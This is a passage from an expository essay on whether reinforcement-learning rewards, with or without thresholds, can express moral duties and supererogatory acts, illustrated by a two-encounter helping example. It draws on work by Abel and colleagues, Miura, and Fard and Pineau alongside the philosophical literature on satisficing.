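The algorithm first computes a visitation vector for each policy it needs to compare. This vector gives the discounted expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value. The vectors for the helping example are:

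| Policy | Help first | Refuse first | Help second | Refuse second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| hn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| nh | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| nn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The rows for hh and nn add up to the same totals as the rows for hn and nh, which is the balance identity again. Policies with the same visitation vector are equally good under every reward. Miura calls a classification consistent if no acceptable policy has the same visitation vector as an unacceptable one, and no reward can express an inconsistent classification.

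We can also see which sets pass by treating the four vectors as points, which form the corners of a rectangle with hh opposite nn. A reward defines a direction, and the optimal policies are the corners furthest in that direction. These can be one corner, the two ends of a side, or all four corners, which gives the same 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 sets as before. They can't be two opposite corners or three corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes a similar structure for problems with several rewards. Deterministic policies are the corners of a many-sided solid, and neighbouring corners on the Pareto front almost always differ in one state.

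With the vectors in hand, the algorithm treats the rewards as unknowns and proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the unacceptable policies that are one action away from an acceptable one, meaning that they differ from it in a single state.
2. It requires all acceptable policies to have the same value.
3. It requires each of the collected policies to be worse than the acceptable ones by at least some margin.
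4. It looks for rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If the largest margin is above 0, it returns the rewards. Otherwise it reports that no reward exists.

In practice we also have to limit the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the margin.

For the duty to help the second person, the acceptable policies are hh and nh. The policies hn and nn are one action away from hh and nh respectively. Setting the values of hh and nh equal gives a(h) = a(n), so the action at the first meeting doesn't affect the ranking. The margin can then be at most 0.9 × (b(h) − b(n)). If rewards must lie between −1 and 0, the largest margin is 0.9, with b(h) = 0 and b(n) = −1. This reward is the same as the allowed-actions reward, up to a constant at the first meeting.

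The duty to help at least once rules out only nn. Giving hh and nh equal value again requires a(h) = a(n), and giving hh and hn equal value requires b(h) = b(n). Helping therefore earns no more than not helping, so nn has the same value as the other policies. The margin can't exceed 0, so the algorithm reports failure.

The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies that are more than one action away from any acceptable policy, because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time without ever lowering the value. If we start from an acceptable policy, this path can't leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be worse. The path therefore ends at an optimal policy inside the set. If we start from an unacceptable policy, the path has to enter the set at some point. The last policy before it enters is one action away from an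 acceptable policy, so it is worse than the acceptable ones, and the policy we started from can't be any better.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of acceptable policies. With |S| states and |A| actions, each policy has |S| × (|A| − 1) neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in the action taken in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues leave out the number of states when they count these neighbours in their proof, but the corrected count is still polynomial.

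But the number of acceptable policies can be enormous. With 20 meetings instead of two, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies, and all but one of them satisfy a duty to help at least once. The algorithm is efficient only relative to the length of that list, whereas a moral theory is normally a short rule.

The allowed-actions theorem often makes the algorithm unnecessary for the equal criterion. If a theory already lists the allowed actions in each state, the designer can write down the reward directly. If it gives a set of acceptable policies instead, and every policy reaches every state, we can list the actions that acceptable policies take in each state and multiply the lengths of the lists. The set meets the criterion if the product equals the number of acceptable policies. For the duty to help the second person, the product is 2 × 1 = 2, which is the number of acceptable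 policies. The duty to help at least once fails, because the product is 2 × 2 = 4 and only three policies are acceptable.

The theorem also shows that a reward needs at most two different values to express such a set. Abel and colleagues also prove that a variant of reward design with only finitely many possible reward values is NP-hard. Their proof concerns policy orderings and 0-or-1 rewards that depend only on the next state, so it does not apply to lists of allowed actions.

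### How often random sets pass

Abel and colleagues also measured how often a reward can express a set of acceptable policies in small environments. For each data point, they tested 200 random sets. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a random transition function, and each set contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, and the amount of randomness in the transitions.

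They also varied how much the acceptable policies differed from one another, which they call the spread of the set. To build a set with a given spread, they started with a random policy and made the others by tossing a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to change the action there.

In nearly every setting, some sets of policies had no reward that met the criterion. Far more sets passed the range criterion than the equal criterion. Larger sets and more spread-out sets passed less often, and the researchers considered the effect of spread perhaps the most striking trend. They caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

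The allowed-actions theorem explains how the size and spread of a set of policies affect whether it passes the equal criterion. Suppose there are four states and three actions, which give 81 deterministic policies, and every policy reaches every state. Every set of one policy passes. A pair passes only if its members differ in a single state, so 324 of the 3,240 pairs pass, or 10%. Only 108 of the 85,320 sets of three pass, or about 0.13%. No set of five passes, because the size of a passing set is the product of the number of actions allowed in each state, and 5 is not a product of numbers from 1 to 3.

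These fractions are weak evidence about how many moral theories a reward can express, because a random set of policies follows no rule, while many moral rules apply state by state, and a reward can always express those. The experiment is better evidence that failures also occur outside carefully constructed examples.

A second experiment, on the small grid with a goal and a fire, tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the algorithm had designed. Whenever the agent tried to move, it had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Both acceptable policies were extremely cautious. In squares next to the fire, an agent following either one tried to move in a safe direction at right angles to the way forward and relied on slipping to make progress.

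The researchers trained agents by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Some agents learned from the designed reward, and others from the usual reward for this grid, which is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. They averaged the results over 50 runs, each with 250 episodes of ten steps. After each episode they measured how closely the agent's current policy matched the nearer of the two acceptable policies, counting only the squares the agent would reach.

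Agents with the designed reward soon learned an acceptable policy. Agents with the usual reward ended close to one but didn't reach it, because that reward makes different policies optimal. Abel and colleagues don't consider this a defect, since the two rewards convey different objectives.

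## One reward with two thresholds

A reward meets the range criterion if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one, so a single threshold can separate the two groups. Abel and colleagues require that, for some number ε, the acceptable policies are exactly those whose value is within ε of the best. Setting ε to 0 gives the equal criterion, so any set that passes the equal criterion also passes the range criterion.

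The converse is false, and the counterexample in their Proposition 3.1 has the form of an imperfect duty. The environment has two states with two actions in each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the first action is helping and the second is refusing, this is the duty to help at least once. This duty fails the equal criterion but meets the range criterion, which doesn't require acceptable policies to tie in value. With a reward of 1 for each act of help, any threshold above 0 and no higher than 0.9 separates the acceptable policies from the one that always refuses.

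A sum of rewards suits this duty because help at one meeting can make up for a refusal at the other. The reward only has to measure how much the agent helps, and the threshold sets how much is enough.

### Three grades

A second threshold can separate supererogatory policies from merely permitted ones. With the same reward and thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the four policies fall into three grades.

| Policy | Value | Cut-offs reached | Status |
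|---|---|---|---|
| hh | 1.9 | 0.5 and 1.5 | Supererogatory |
| hn | 1 | 0.5 | Merely permitted |
| nh | 0.9 | 0.5 | Merely permitted |
| nn | 0 | None | Forbidden |

These grades are a simple partial ordering of policies, the second kind of task that Abel and colleagues study. In their example, Alice marks some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and has no view about the rest. Here the ordering places hh strictly above both hn and nh, and each of those strictly above nn. It doesn't compare hn with nh.

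To find the rewards that produce this ordering, let a(h) and a(n) again be the rewards for helping and refusing at the first meeting, and b(h) and b(n) those at the second. Then

V(hh) − V(nh) = V(hn) − V(nn) = a(h) − a(n)

V(hh) − V(hn) = V(nh) − V(nn) = 0.9 × (b(h) − b(n))

All these differences must be positive, so a reward produces the three grades, with suitably placed cut-offs, exactly when helping earns more than refusing at each meeting. For larger problems, Abel and colleagues give a linear program with one constraint for each comparison in the ordering.

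This condition is very loose. Suppose help earns 1 at the first meeting and 100 at the second. The values of hh, nh, hn and nn are then 91, 90, 1 and 0, and cut-offs at 0.5 and 90.5 give the same three grades. But nh and hn, both merely permitted, now differ by 89, while nh is only 1 below the supererogatory hh. A reward that gets the grades right may not be a sensible measure of how much better one policy is than another.

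McNamara's scheme puts the upper cut-off just above the lowest permitted level. If we read that level directly off the reward, it contains only nh, and hn counts as beyond the call merely because of discounting. A cut-off of 1.5 avoids this mistake by keeping hn and nh in the same grade.

Two cut-offs do not capture every distinction among permitted acts. In one of McNamara's cases, a mail carrier passing a burning building can rescue one child, or rescue twins at even greater risk. The least she can do is stay outside and direct the fire engines. Both rescues go beyond the call of duty, but rescuing the twins is better. Distinguishing the two rescues requires either a third cut-off or looking at the values themselves.

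### Why the cut-offs stay outside the reward

A designer might try to build the cut-offs into the reward, so that it ranks policies in exactly three levels. This works in the example if we consider only deterministic policies and adjust the reward for discounting. The policies then have values of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

The reward's ranking no longer matches the moral grading when we include policies that randomise. As we raise an agent's probability of helping at both meetings from 0 to 1, its value passes through every number from 0 to 2. The reward's ranking therefore has infinitely many levels, while the moral grading still has three. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no single Markov reward ranks policies by how many thresholds they meet, provided some policies meet one of the thresholds and others miss it. Each threshold may apply to a different reward.

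A threshold can also express objectives that rewards alone cannot, even rewards that depend on the whole history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One of them computes a policy's value from a Markov reward and then applies a function to that value. If the function is 1 from 0.5 upwards and 0 below, the objective can be to make some course of events at least 50% likely, with no credit for making it likelier. Without such a function, any reward that favours that course of events is maximised by making it as likely as possible.

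### The geometry of a threshold

Miura proves (Proposition 2) that one reward and one threshold are enough exactly when the convex hull of the acceptable policies' visitation vectors does not meet the convex hull of the unacceptable policies' vectors. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, so the hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle.

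A policy's value is its visitation vector multiplied by the rewards, so a weighted average of vectors has the same weighted average of values. If every acceptable policy reaches the threshold and every unacceptable policy falls short, the same is true of all the points in their respective hulls, so the hulls can't meet. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, a standard theorem of geometry shows that a flat boundary can separate them. The direction perpendicular to the boundary gives the rewards, and the boundary's position gives the threshold.

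Since the vectors in the two-encounter example are the corners of a rectangle, we can check the four duties by drawing their hulls.

| Duty | Acceptable hull | Unacceptable hull | Do they meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the second person | Side from hh to nh | Side from hn to nn | No |
| Help at least once | Triangle hh, hn, nh | Point nn | No |
| Treat both people alike | Diagonal from hh to nn | Diagonal from hn to nh | Yes, at the centre |
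| Help exactly one person | Diagonal from hn to nh | Diagonal from hh to nn | Yes, at the centre |

So the duty to treat people alike and the duty to help exactly one person still fail. The balance identity leads to the same result, because two acceptable values can't both exceed two unacceptable values with the same sum.

These are the only two sets that fail in this environment. Of the 15 non-empty sets of policies, 13 pass the range criterion, compared with 9 that pass the equal criterion. The advantage remains in longer versions of the example, but both fractions shrink:

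| Meetings | Non-empty sets | Pass the range criterion | Pass the equal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 255 | 103 | 27 |
| 4 | 65,535 | 1,881 | 81 |

The proof by Abel and colleagues also provides a quick test. If a set passes the range criterion, we can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The duty to treat people alike fails this test because every route from hh to nn goes through hn or nh, which are unacceptable under that duty. The duty to help exactly one person also fails, since every route from hn to nh goes through hh or nn.

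Passing this test is not enough. Suppose there are three meetings, and the agent may start helping at any of them but must not stop once it starts. The acceptable policies are nnn, nnh, nhh and hhh, and each differs from the next in a single state. But the midpoint between nnn and hhh is also the midpoint between hnh and nhn, which are both unacceptable. The hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable policies therefore meet, so no reward and threshold can express this duty.

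The geometry also shows a weakness in the treatment of the duty to help at least once. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each meeting has a 25% chance of helping nobody, so a strict theory might forbid its policy. But the policy's visitation vector is at the centre of the rectangle, halfway between those of hn and nh, so its value is the average of theirs under every reward. Any threshold that permits hn and nh must also permit the coin-tossing policy. The range criterion works here because Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies.

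Leaving a policy unclassified, as Miura allows, helps more under the range criterion than under the equal one. Suppose a designer is sure that the agent should help one person but unsure whether helping both is wrong. A reward of 1 for each act of help and a cut-off of 0.5 separate hn and nh from nn, and the unclassified policy, hh, has the highest value. If the designer later decides that hh is wrong, neither this reward nor any other will work.

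### When helping twice is forbidden

Generosity often has a limit. Someone who gives blood does a good thing that nobody requires, but should not give again the next day. Suppose that the agent in the two-encounter example has enough to help one stranger, but would neglect its dependants if it helped both. Helping one is then supererogatory, helping neither is merely permitted, and helping both is forbidden.

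One reward and one threshold can separate the permitted policies from the forbidden one. With a reward of −1 for each act of help, the values of nn, nh, hn and hh are 0, −0.9, −1 and −1.9. A cut-off of −1.5 permits the first three and forbids hh. But this reward wrongly ranks helping neither above helping one.

No other reward does better. Suppose that some reward gives every permitted policy a higher value than hh. Then V(hh) < V(nh). These two policies differ only at the first meeting, where hh helps and nh refuses, so

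a(h) − a(n) = V(hh) − V(nh) < 0.

The policies hn and nn also differ only at the first meeting, so

V(hn) − V(nn) = a(h) − a(n) < 0.

Helping only the first person is therefore worse than helping neither. If we start from V(hh) < V(hn) instead, the same argument shows that helping only the second person is worse than helping neither. So every reward that gets permission right in this case must rank the merely permitted policy strictly above both supererogatory ones. The proof works for any discount factor above 0.

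Help at one meeting must add the same amount to a policy's value whatever happens at the other, so a reward that makes a second act of help bad enough to forbid also makes a single act of help bad. In terms of sets, the three grades require one reward to meet the range criterion for both the permitted policies and the supererogatory ones. The supererogatory policies, hn and nh, are opposite corners of the rectangle, so no reward can put both above the other two.

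We could drop the requirement that forbidden policies have the lowest values, since McNamara's scheme ranks only permitted alternatives. A reward of 1 for each act of help ranks the three permitted policies correctly. If we then called a policy merely permitted below a cut-off of 0.5, supererogatory between 0.5 and 1.5, and forbidden above 1.5, all four verdicts would be right. Subramani and colleagues' scheme allows this because it lets us apply any function to a policy's value.

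The same cut-offs can also express the duties that a single threshold could not. Policies with values between the cut-offs are acceptable under the duty to help exactly one, and policies with values outside them are acceptable under the duty to treat people alike. The standard framework cannot express these duties because it requires a higher value to be always at least as acceptable as a lower one.

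Without that rule, the reward still classifies policies, but maximising it no longer guides an agent correctly, because the forbidden policy has the highest value in the dependants case. The agent would have to maximise the further function instead, and Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 formalisms is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Another option would be a separate reward for the duty to dependants.

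### What fixes the cut-offs

A reward does not determine where its cut-offs should go, and a cut-off has meaning only relative to the reward's scale. If we multiply every reward in the original example by ten, the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 have to become 5 and 15 to keep the same verdicts. If we instead subtract 2 from every reward, they have to become −3.3 and −2.3.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers agents that make a single choice in response to each input. It proves that two rewards rank all policies identically, including randomised ones, only if multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant turns the policies' values under one reward into their values under the other. The proof relies on mixing two policies, which averages their values under both rewards. Visitation vectors can also be averaged, so the same result holds for policies that make a sequence of choices.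 The ranking therefore fixes the values up to a choice of unit and zero point, and a designer who has chosen these still has to choose the cut-offs.

The exact lower cut-off matters less if the agent never randomises. In the original example, any lower cut-off above 0 and up to 0.9 gives the same verdicts on the four deterministic policies. The choice matters more if the agent helps with the same probability p at each meeting, a policy with value 1.9p. A cut-off of 0.5 permits the agent to help only about 26% of the time, which leaves a 54% chance that it helps nobody. A cut-off of 0.9 raises the minimum to about 47% and lowers that chance to 28%.

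One response is to drop cut-offs, as scalar consequentialism does. Chappell's *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* describes this view as having no moral requirements and only judging acts as better or worse than their alternatives. A reward suits the view because the theory needs only a ranking of policies. But a theory without requirements has no duties to exceed, so it has no place for supererogation as defined here. Chappell argues that the main insights of the scalar view are compatible with those of theories that require the best and theories that require only what is good enough. One ranking could accommodate all three, with one threshold at the top for what is best and a lower one for what is good enough.

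Satisficing theories require only what is good enough, but they differ on what counts as good enough. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two versions. On the absolute-level version, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed level of goodness. On the comparative version, it is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. The ε of Abel and colleagues is comparative in form.

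In a single environment, the two versions can give the same verdicts. With a best value of 1.9, reaching 0.5 is the same as coming within 1.4 of the best. The verdicts can differ when the environment changes. If there is a third meeting, the best value rises to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. One act of help is still enough to reach 0.5, but coming within 1.4 of the best now takes two. If there is only one meeting, the best value is 1, and an agent is within 1.4 of it even if it refuses to help the only person it meets. A designer who wants the same duty in several environments has to decide what should stay fixed.

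*When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* compares three quantities that could set the standard. Michael Slote suggests the utility an act produces, Chappell suggests the burden it places on the agent, and the article itself proposes the ratio between the two. All three are responses to the objection that utilitarianism demands too much.

A minimum level of utility is already a cut-off on a reward that measures utility. A limit on burden can set the cut-off indirectly. Suppose morality can demand the effort of one act of help but not of two, and the agent must do at least as much good as is possible within that limit. If hh, hn, nh and nn have values 2, 1, 1 and 0, the lower cut-off is 1.

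A ratio looks harder to express, because dividing one total by another does not give a sum of rewards. But if the burden is positive, requiring the good to be at least k times the burden is the same as requiring

good − k × burden ≥ 0.

If both quantities are discounted sums, the left-hand side is the value of a policy under a single Markov reward, which at each step is the good done minus k times the burden borne. The cut-off is then always 0, and the moral judgement lies in the choice of k. For a policy that does no good and involves no burden, the ratio is undefined but the value under this reward is 0, so the test permits it unless the theory adds a separate rule about doing nothing.

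## What a reward-maximising agent does with optional good acts

Knowing that a reward sorts policies correctly is not enough to predict how an agent that maximises it will behave. The sorting covers every policy, but the agent follows only one, and the designer's cut-offs don't affect which one.

### Ties and top scores

Suppose helping strangers is never required. A reward of 0 for every act then meets the equal criterion, because all four policies are acceptable and all have a value of 0. Which policy the agent follows depends on how its program breaks ties. A program that takes the first action on its list will always help if "help" comes first and never help if "refuse" does. A program that picks at random at each meeting will follow each policy a quarter of the time. Under the duty to help the second person, a reward of −1 for refusing that person ensures that they get help, but whether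 the first person gets help still depends on how the program breaks ties.

Ties are also easily broken. If helping uses a little electricity and the designer adds a penalty of 0.001 for it, the agent will never help the first person. An agent that learns from noisy experience can develop a similar habit without any penalty, because its estimates of two equal values will rarely be exactly equal.

Thresholds lead to a different result. With a reward of 1 for each act of help, a maximiser always helps both people, wherever the cut-off is. A cut-off of 1.5 makes hh the only acceptable policy, a cut-off of 0.5 requires helping at least once, and a cut-off of 0 permits everything. Nobody could therefore tell from the agent's behaviour which of these moral views the designer held. Helping both people is supererogatory under the two lower cut-offs, but the agent treats it as if it were required.

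A maximiser can also avoid supererogatory acts altogether. When helping both strangers means neglecting dependants, every reward that makes helping both (hh) the worst policy also ranks helping neither (nn) above helping only one (hn or nh). A maximiser therefore never helps anyone, although helping one person would be permitted and better.

| Moral view | Reward | Permitted | What a maximiser does |
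|---|---|---|---|
| Helping is never required | 0 for every act | All four | Any of the four |
| Help the second person | −1 for refusing the second person | hh, nh | Either of the two |
| Help at least once | 1 for each act of help | hh, hn, nh | hh |
| Help at most one person | −1 for each act of help | hn, nh, nn | nn |

In every row the agent does something permitted, so a designer who only wants to prevent wrongdoing may be satisfied. But always doing the supererogatory thing can burden other people. A delivery robot that stops to help every stranger will deliver late, and its customers never agreed to the delay.

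### Why the best act might not be required

Philosophers call a similar question "the paradox of supererogation": if an act is morally best, why is it not required? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reply is that "ought" has two senses. "You ought to see the current Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, while "You ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may be binding. A recommendation leaves people free to do something less good. A reward doesn't distinguish recommendations from requirements. The extra 0.9 that hh earns over hn could stand for either, and a maximiser responds in the same way.

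The question is especially pressing for maximising consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if the agent could have brought about a better outcome. The demandingness objection is that this requires too much of people. In a version of the example with 1,000 meetings, the agent would have to help 1,000 times. *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) points out that such opportunities keep arising in the real world, because so many people are in need and we can readily help them from a distance. The problem therefore also threatens views that accept only seemingly common-sense duties to help.

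In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case cites two philosophers who take the objection seriously. Brad Hooker thinks many people would, on reflection, find it unreasonable for morality to demand so much self-sacrifice, and Liam Murphy writes that such demands strike almost everyone as absurd. Others accept that morality may be this demanding.

### Doing enough

Satisficing consequentialism, which Michael Slote defends, permits any outcome that is good enough. In the two-encounter example, the cut-off could be 0.5, so that helping once is enough and helping twice is better. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) objects that every version of the view permits people to prevent a better outcome for the sake of a worse one.

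Suppose instead that, at the second meeting, a passer-by is about to help the person, and the agent can just as easily stand aside or get in the way. If each person who receives help counts for 1, an agent that helps the first person gets a total of 1.9 if it then stands aside and 1 if it obstructs the passer-by. Both totals are above 0.5, so both policies are permitted, although the obstruction does harm and benefits nobody. A penalty of 1 for obstruction would lower the second total to 0.1 and rule that policy out. But an agent that helped two people before obstructing help for a third would still be permitted, with a total of 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09, because good deeds can offset bad ones in a sum.

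Some satisficers respond by taking personal sacrifice into account, but Bradley argues that these attempts fail. Chappell's later version, which limits how much willpower a situation can require, does rule out the obstruction. As Slater explains it in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, people must also do at least as much good as they could with the effort they make, and standing aside is just as easy and does more good. Slater remains unconvinced, partly because restraint also takes effort. If a furious man would need more willpower than the limit to keep himself from hitting someone, the theory seems to permit him to do it.

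Dreier's *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't* (2004) distinguishes satisficing in ethics from satisficing in one's own interest. In one example, Hannah is selling her house and decides to accept the first bid above $200,000. She seems to be settling for less than the best price, but a defender of maximising can also explain her choice, because she can't wait indefinitely for bids.

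Dreier sees the same threat to ethical and rational satisficing: we may be unable to say what is good without already saying what people should aim at. If "better" just meant "more worth aiming at", aiming at less than the best would make no sense. He argues that only ethical satisficing survives this threat, and he appeals to supererogation to motivate the distinction, since common-sense morality already treats some acts as better without requiring them. This won't persuade someone like Pybus, who denies that any act is supererogatory.

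Dreier's problem also arises for reward. A designer can use a reward to measure moral goodness and add a cut-off for what is good enough, but a maximiser aims to get as much of that reward as possible. An agent built to stop searching at the first policy with a value of at least 0.5 might follow hh, hn or nh, but its search order would decide which, much as the order of a list decides a tie.

Scalar consequentialism, whose best-known defender is Alastair Norcross, is appealing partly because any cut-off looks arbitrary. With a cut-off of 0.95, hn is permitted and nh is forbidden, although their values differ by only 0.1. The scalar view has no cut-off to justify, and because it requires no act at all, it doesn't have to explain why the best act isn't required. Case argues, however, that neither scalar nor satisficing consequentialism is less demanding than the maximising kind. A reward-maximising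 agent, at least, behaves the same under all three, because it follows the ranking they share and helps both people.

### Cost as a justification

People can take less than the best for different reasons. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker imagines Suzy, who sometimes takes less because the lesser option already gives her what she really wants. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but sometimes takes less because the better option would mean giving up something else she cares about. Mary's kind of reason is easier to include in a reward, and an obvious example is what an agent gives up by helping.

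The simplest way to account for the agent's sacrifice is to subtract it from the reward. If each act of help does 1 unit of good and the agent sacrifices c units to do it, the reward is 1 − c. A maximiser then helps both people if c is below 1 and neither if c is above 1. It has a choice only if c is exactly 1, because all the policies then tie. Subtracting the sacrifice changes when the agent helps but doesn't make helping optional.

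Portmore gives the agent's sacrifice a different role. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, nonmoral reasons can prevent moral reasons from creating a requirement. Someone may have a good moral reason to go and help a community stricken with AIDS, but need not go, because of the risk to their health and the loss of projects that matter to them. The main objection is that this seems to make supererogatory acts irrational, because if the reasons against going are stronger overall, a person who goes acts against the balance of reasons. Critics add that many supererogatory acts are rational, and that a moral theory shouldn't encourage irrational ones.

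Joseph Raz's account, which the Encyclopedia also describes, starts from the opposite assumption. The reasons for the good act may be conclusive, but people are also permitted to disregard them because they are free to pursue their own goals. We can't represent this permission by giving the agent extra reward for refusing, because that would give it a reason to refuse, whereas Raz's permission only lets it set aside its reasons to help. Some defenders of supererogation object that accounts of this kind treat the good act as a duty from which people are exempt, and so neglect its positive value.

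A third approach distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only justify it. Knoks and Streit's *Beyond reasons and obligations* develops a formal theory of this kind, and Muñoz and Pummer's *Supererogation and conditional obligation* also traces supererogation to a clash between the two kinds of reason. On a simple version, the stranger's need is a requiring reason to help, with strength 1, and the agent's sacrifice is a justifying reason to refuse, with strength c. Refusing is permitted if c is at least 1, and helping is always permitted because the sacrifice never requires anyone to refuse. If c is 2, the agent may do either, but a maximiser whose reward for helping is 1 − c would get −1 for it and would always refuse.

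The difference comes from keeping the two strengths separate instead of combining them into one number. Muñoz's *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* concludes that supererogation makes sense only if what makes acts right has several dimensions and depends on comparisons between options. But separating the dimensions may not solve the puzzle. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Katie Steele discusses the popular idea that one moral point of view determines which acts are permissible and another ranks the permissible acts. She finds the idea illuminating but argues that it only pushes the paradox one step back. If the second point of view is also moral, one can still ask why it doesn't affect what is required.

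The cost condition in Benn's definition serves only to separate the bare minimum from what goes beyond it. She doesn't claim that cost explains why some good acts are not required, and her account allows duties to be extremely demanding.

The condition has an awkward consequence when a good act places no extra burden on the agent. In a case that Benn takes from Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, Olivia has a spare baseball ticket and a recently widowed neighbour who loves the game. Benn holds that if giving the ticket away is no more of a burden to Olivia than leaving it at home, both acts are the bare minimum, so the gift is not supererogatory. Olivia may still deserve credit for it. The gift does count as supererogatory on the leaner definition, which omits this condition.

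Another hard case is someone who enjoys helping at a soup kitchen and would be less happy at home. Helping seems to involve no sacrifice for this person. If supererogation requires sacrifice, the people who most enjoy doing good would have the fewest chances to go beyond duty. Benn avoids this result by leaving out the pleasure of doing good when measuring sacrifice. A reward-maximising agent raises the same difficulty. If it gets a reward of 1 for each act of help and we measure sacrifice by lost reward, helping both people involves no sacrifice, because no other policy earns more. We would need a separate measure of sacrifice, such as time or energy.

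### Menus of permitted actions

There may be moral value in the freedom to do less than the best. *The Enemy of the Good* (Benn, 2018) discusses the argument that supererogatory acts let people exercise their autonomy because, unlike duties, they carry no threat of sanctions if left undone. A designer might also want a person rather than the machine to choose between permitted options. The designer could leave the choice open by giving that person a menu of the allowed actions in each state.

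Mahdi Milani Fard and Joelle Pineau introduced such menus in 2011, in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*. They had in mind systems that advise doctors, who are unlikely to accept software that names one treatment and leaves no room for their own judgement. Later authors call the menus set-valued policies. A menu's worst-case value is the expected total reward if the user always picks the worst action offered. In every state, this value must be within a fixed margin of the best possible value. To calculate the worst case, Fard and Pineau reverse the sign of every reward and find the best policy that uses only actions on the menu.

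Fard and Pineau look for menus where adding any other action would break the guarantee. There can be several such menus, and combining two of them may break the guarantee. This happens in the two-encounter example if each act of help earns 1 and the guaranteed total from the start must be at least 0.5, which requires the agent to help at least once.

| First meeting | Second meeting | Policies offered | Worst-case value |
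|---|---|---|---|
| Help only | Help or refuse | hh, hn | 1 |
| Help or refuse | Help only | hh, nh | 0.9 |
| Help or refuse | Help or refuse | hh, hn, nh, nn | 0 |

The first two menus keep the guarantee and the third breaks it, so the designer has to give up either hn or nh.

The duty gives no reason to prefer one of these menus, so technical details may settle the choice. Fard and Pineau look for the menu with the most actions, but both have three. Their integer program breaks such ties by worst-case value. If only the value from the start counts, it picks the first menu, whose worst-case value is 1 compared with 0.9 for the second, a difference due only to discounting.

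Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, adapted the idea so that an agent can learn menus from experience, without a model of the environment. They warn against the shortcut of listing every action that would be nearly optimal if all later choices were the best ones. Suppose the margin is 1.2. Refusing the first person and then helping the second gives 0.9, which is 1 below the best total, so the shortcut lists refusing at the first meeting. It also lists refusing at the second meeting, which again loses 1. A user who refuses both times ends up 1.9 below the best total, outside the margin. In a test on an 8-by-8 grid, the shortcut produced menus whose worst-case value was under 10% of the best when the margin was 90% or more.

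Tang and colleagues instead assume that the user will pick the worst action on later menus. In the example, we work backwards from the second meeting. Refusing at that meeting is within the margin, so it goes on the menu. Refusing the first person could then lead to a total of 0, so it stays off the menu, which leaves hh and hn.

The result also depends on whether the margin is a fixed amount or a percentage. Tang and colleagues prefer a percentage of the best value still achievable in each state, because a loss that a healthy patient can bear may be devastating for a sick one. In the two-encounter example, a fixed margin of at least 1 and below 1.9 allows either pair of policies. With a percentage margin, refusing the second person always loses 100% of the value still achievable, even if the agent has already helped the first, so any margin from about 53% to just under 100% allows only hh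 and nh.

Tang and colleagues also tested their method on hospital records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours the system could recommend any of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death. With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one action on the menu. Two methods of estimating results from past records put the value of these menus about 8% and 3% below that of the best policy. A doctor could choose between the treatments on a menu by considering side effects, which the reward left out.

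Moral latitude can be much wider than 5%. For example, an agent that helps one person instead of two gives up about half of the best total. Tang and colleagues found that their method could become unstable when the margin was close to 100% and the agent could return to earlier states.

Menus also leave out a larger share of the permitted policies as the duty becomes more demanding. With 20 meetings and a duty to help at least once, the largest safe menu requires help at one chosen meeting and leaves the other 19 open. It offers 2¹⁹, or 524,288, of the 1,048,575 permitted policies, about half. If the duty is to help at least ten times, the menu must require help at ten particular meetings, and it offers 1,024 of the 616,666 permitted policies, or about 0.17%. The more recent method of Huynh, Parker and Feng also selects allowed actions state by state, so it has the same limitation.

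A person or another agent still has to choose from the menu. Fard and Pineau tested menus as hints in a web navigation task, and people who had the hints did better than people or computers working alone. If the chooser is another reward-maximising agent, its own reward will determine whether it ever picks the supererogatory option.

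## Using several rewards: limits, priorities and trade-offs

When helping both strangers means neglecting dependants, a single reward has to measure both the good the agent does for the strangers and the harm to the dependants. We could instead give the agent a separate reward for each and total the rewards separately. Every policy then has a value for each reward, and the designer needs a rule for using these values to decide which policies are acceptable or to rank them.

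### A minimum for every reward

In Miura's rule, each reward has a minimum, and a policy is acceptable if its value on every reward reaches that reward's minimum. Two rewards are enough to express the duty to help exactly one person. A help reward gives 1 for each act of help and has a minimum of 0.5. A restraint reward gives −1 for each act of help and has a minimum of −1.5.

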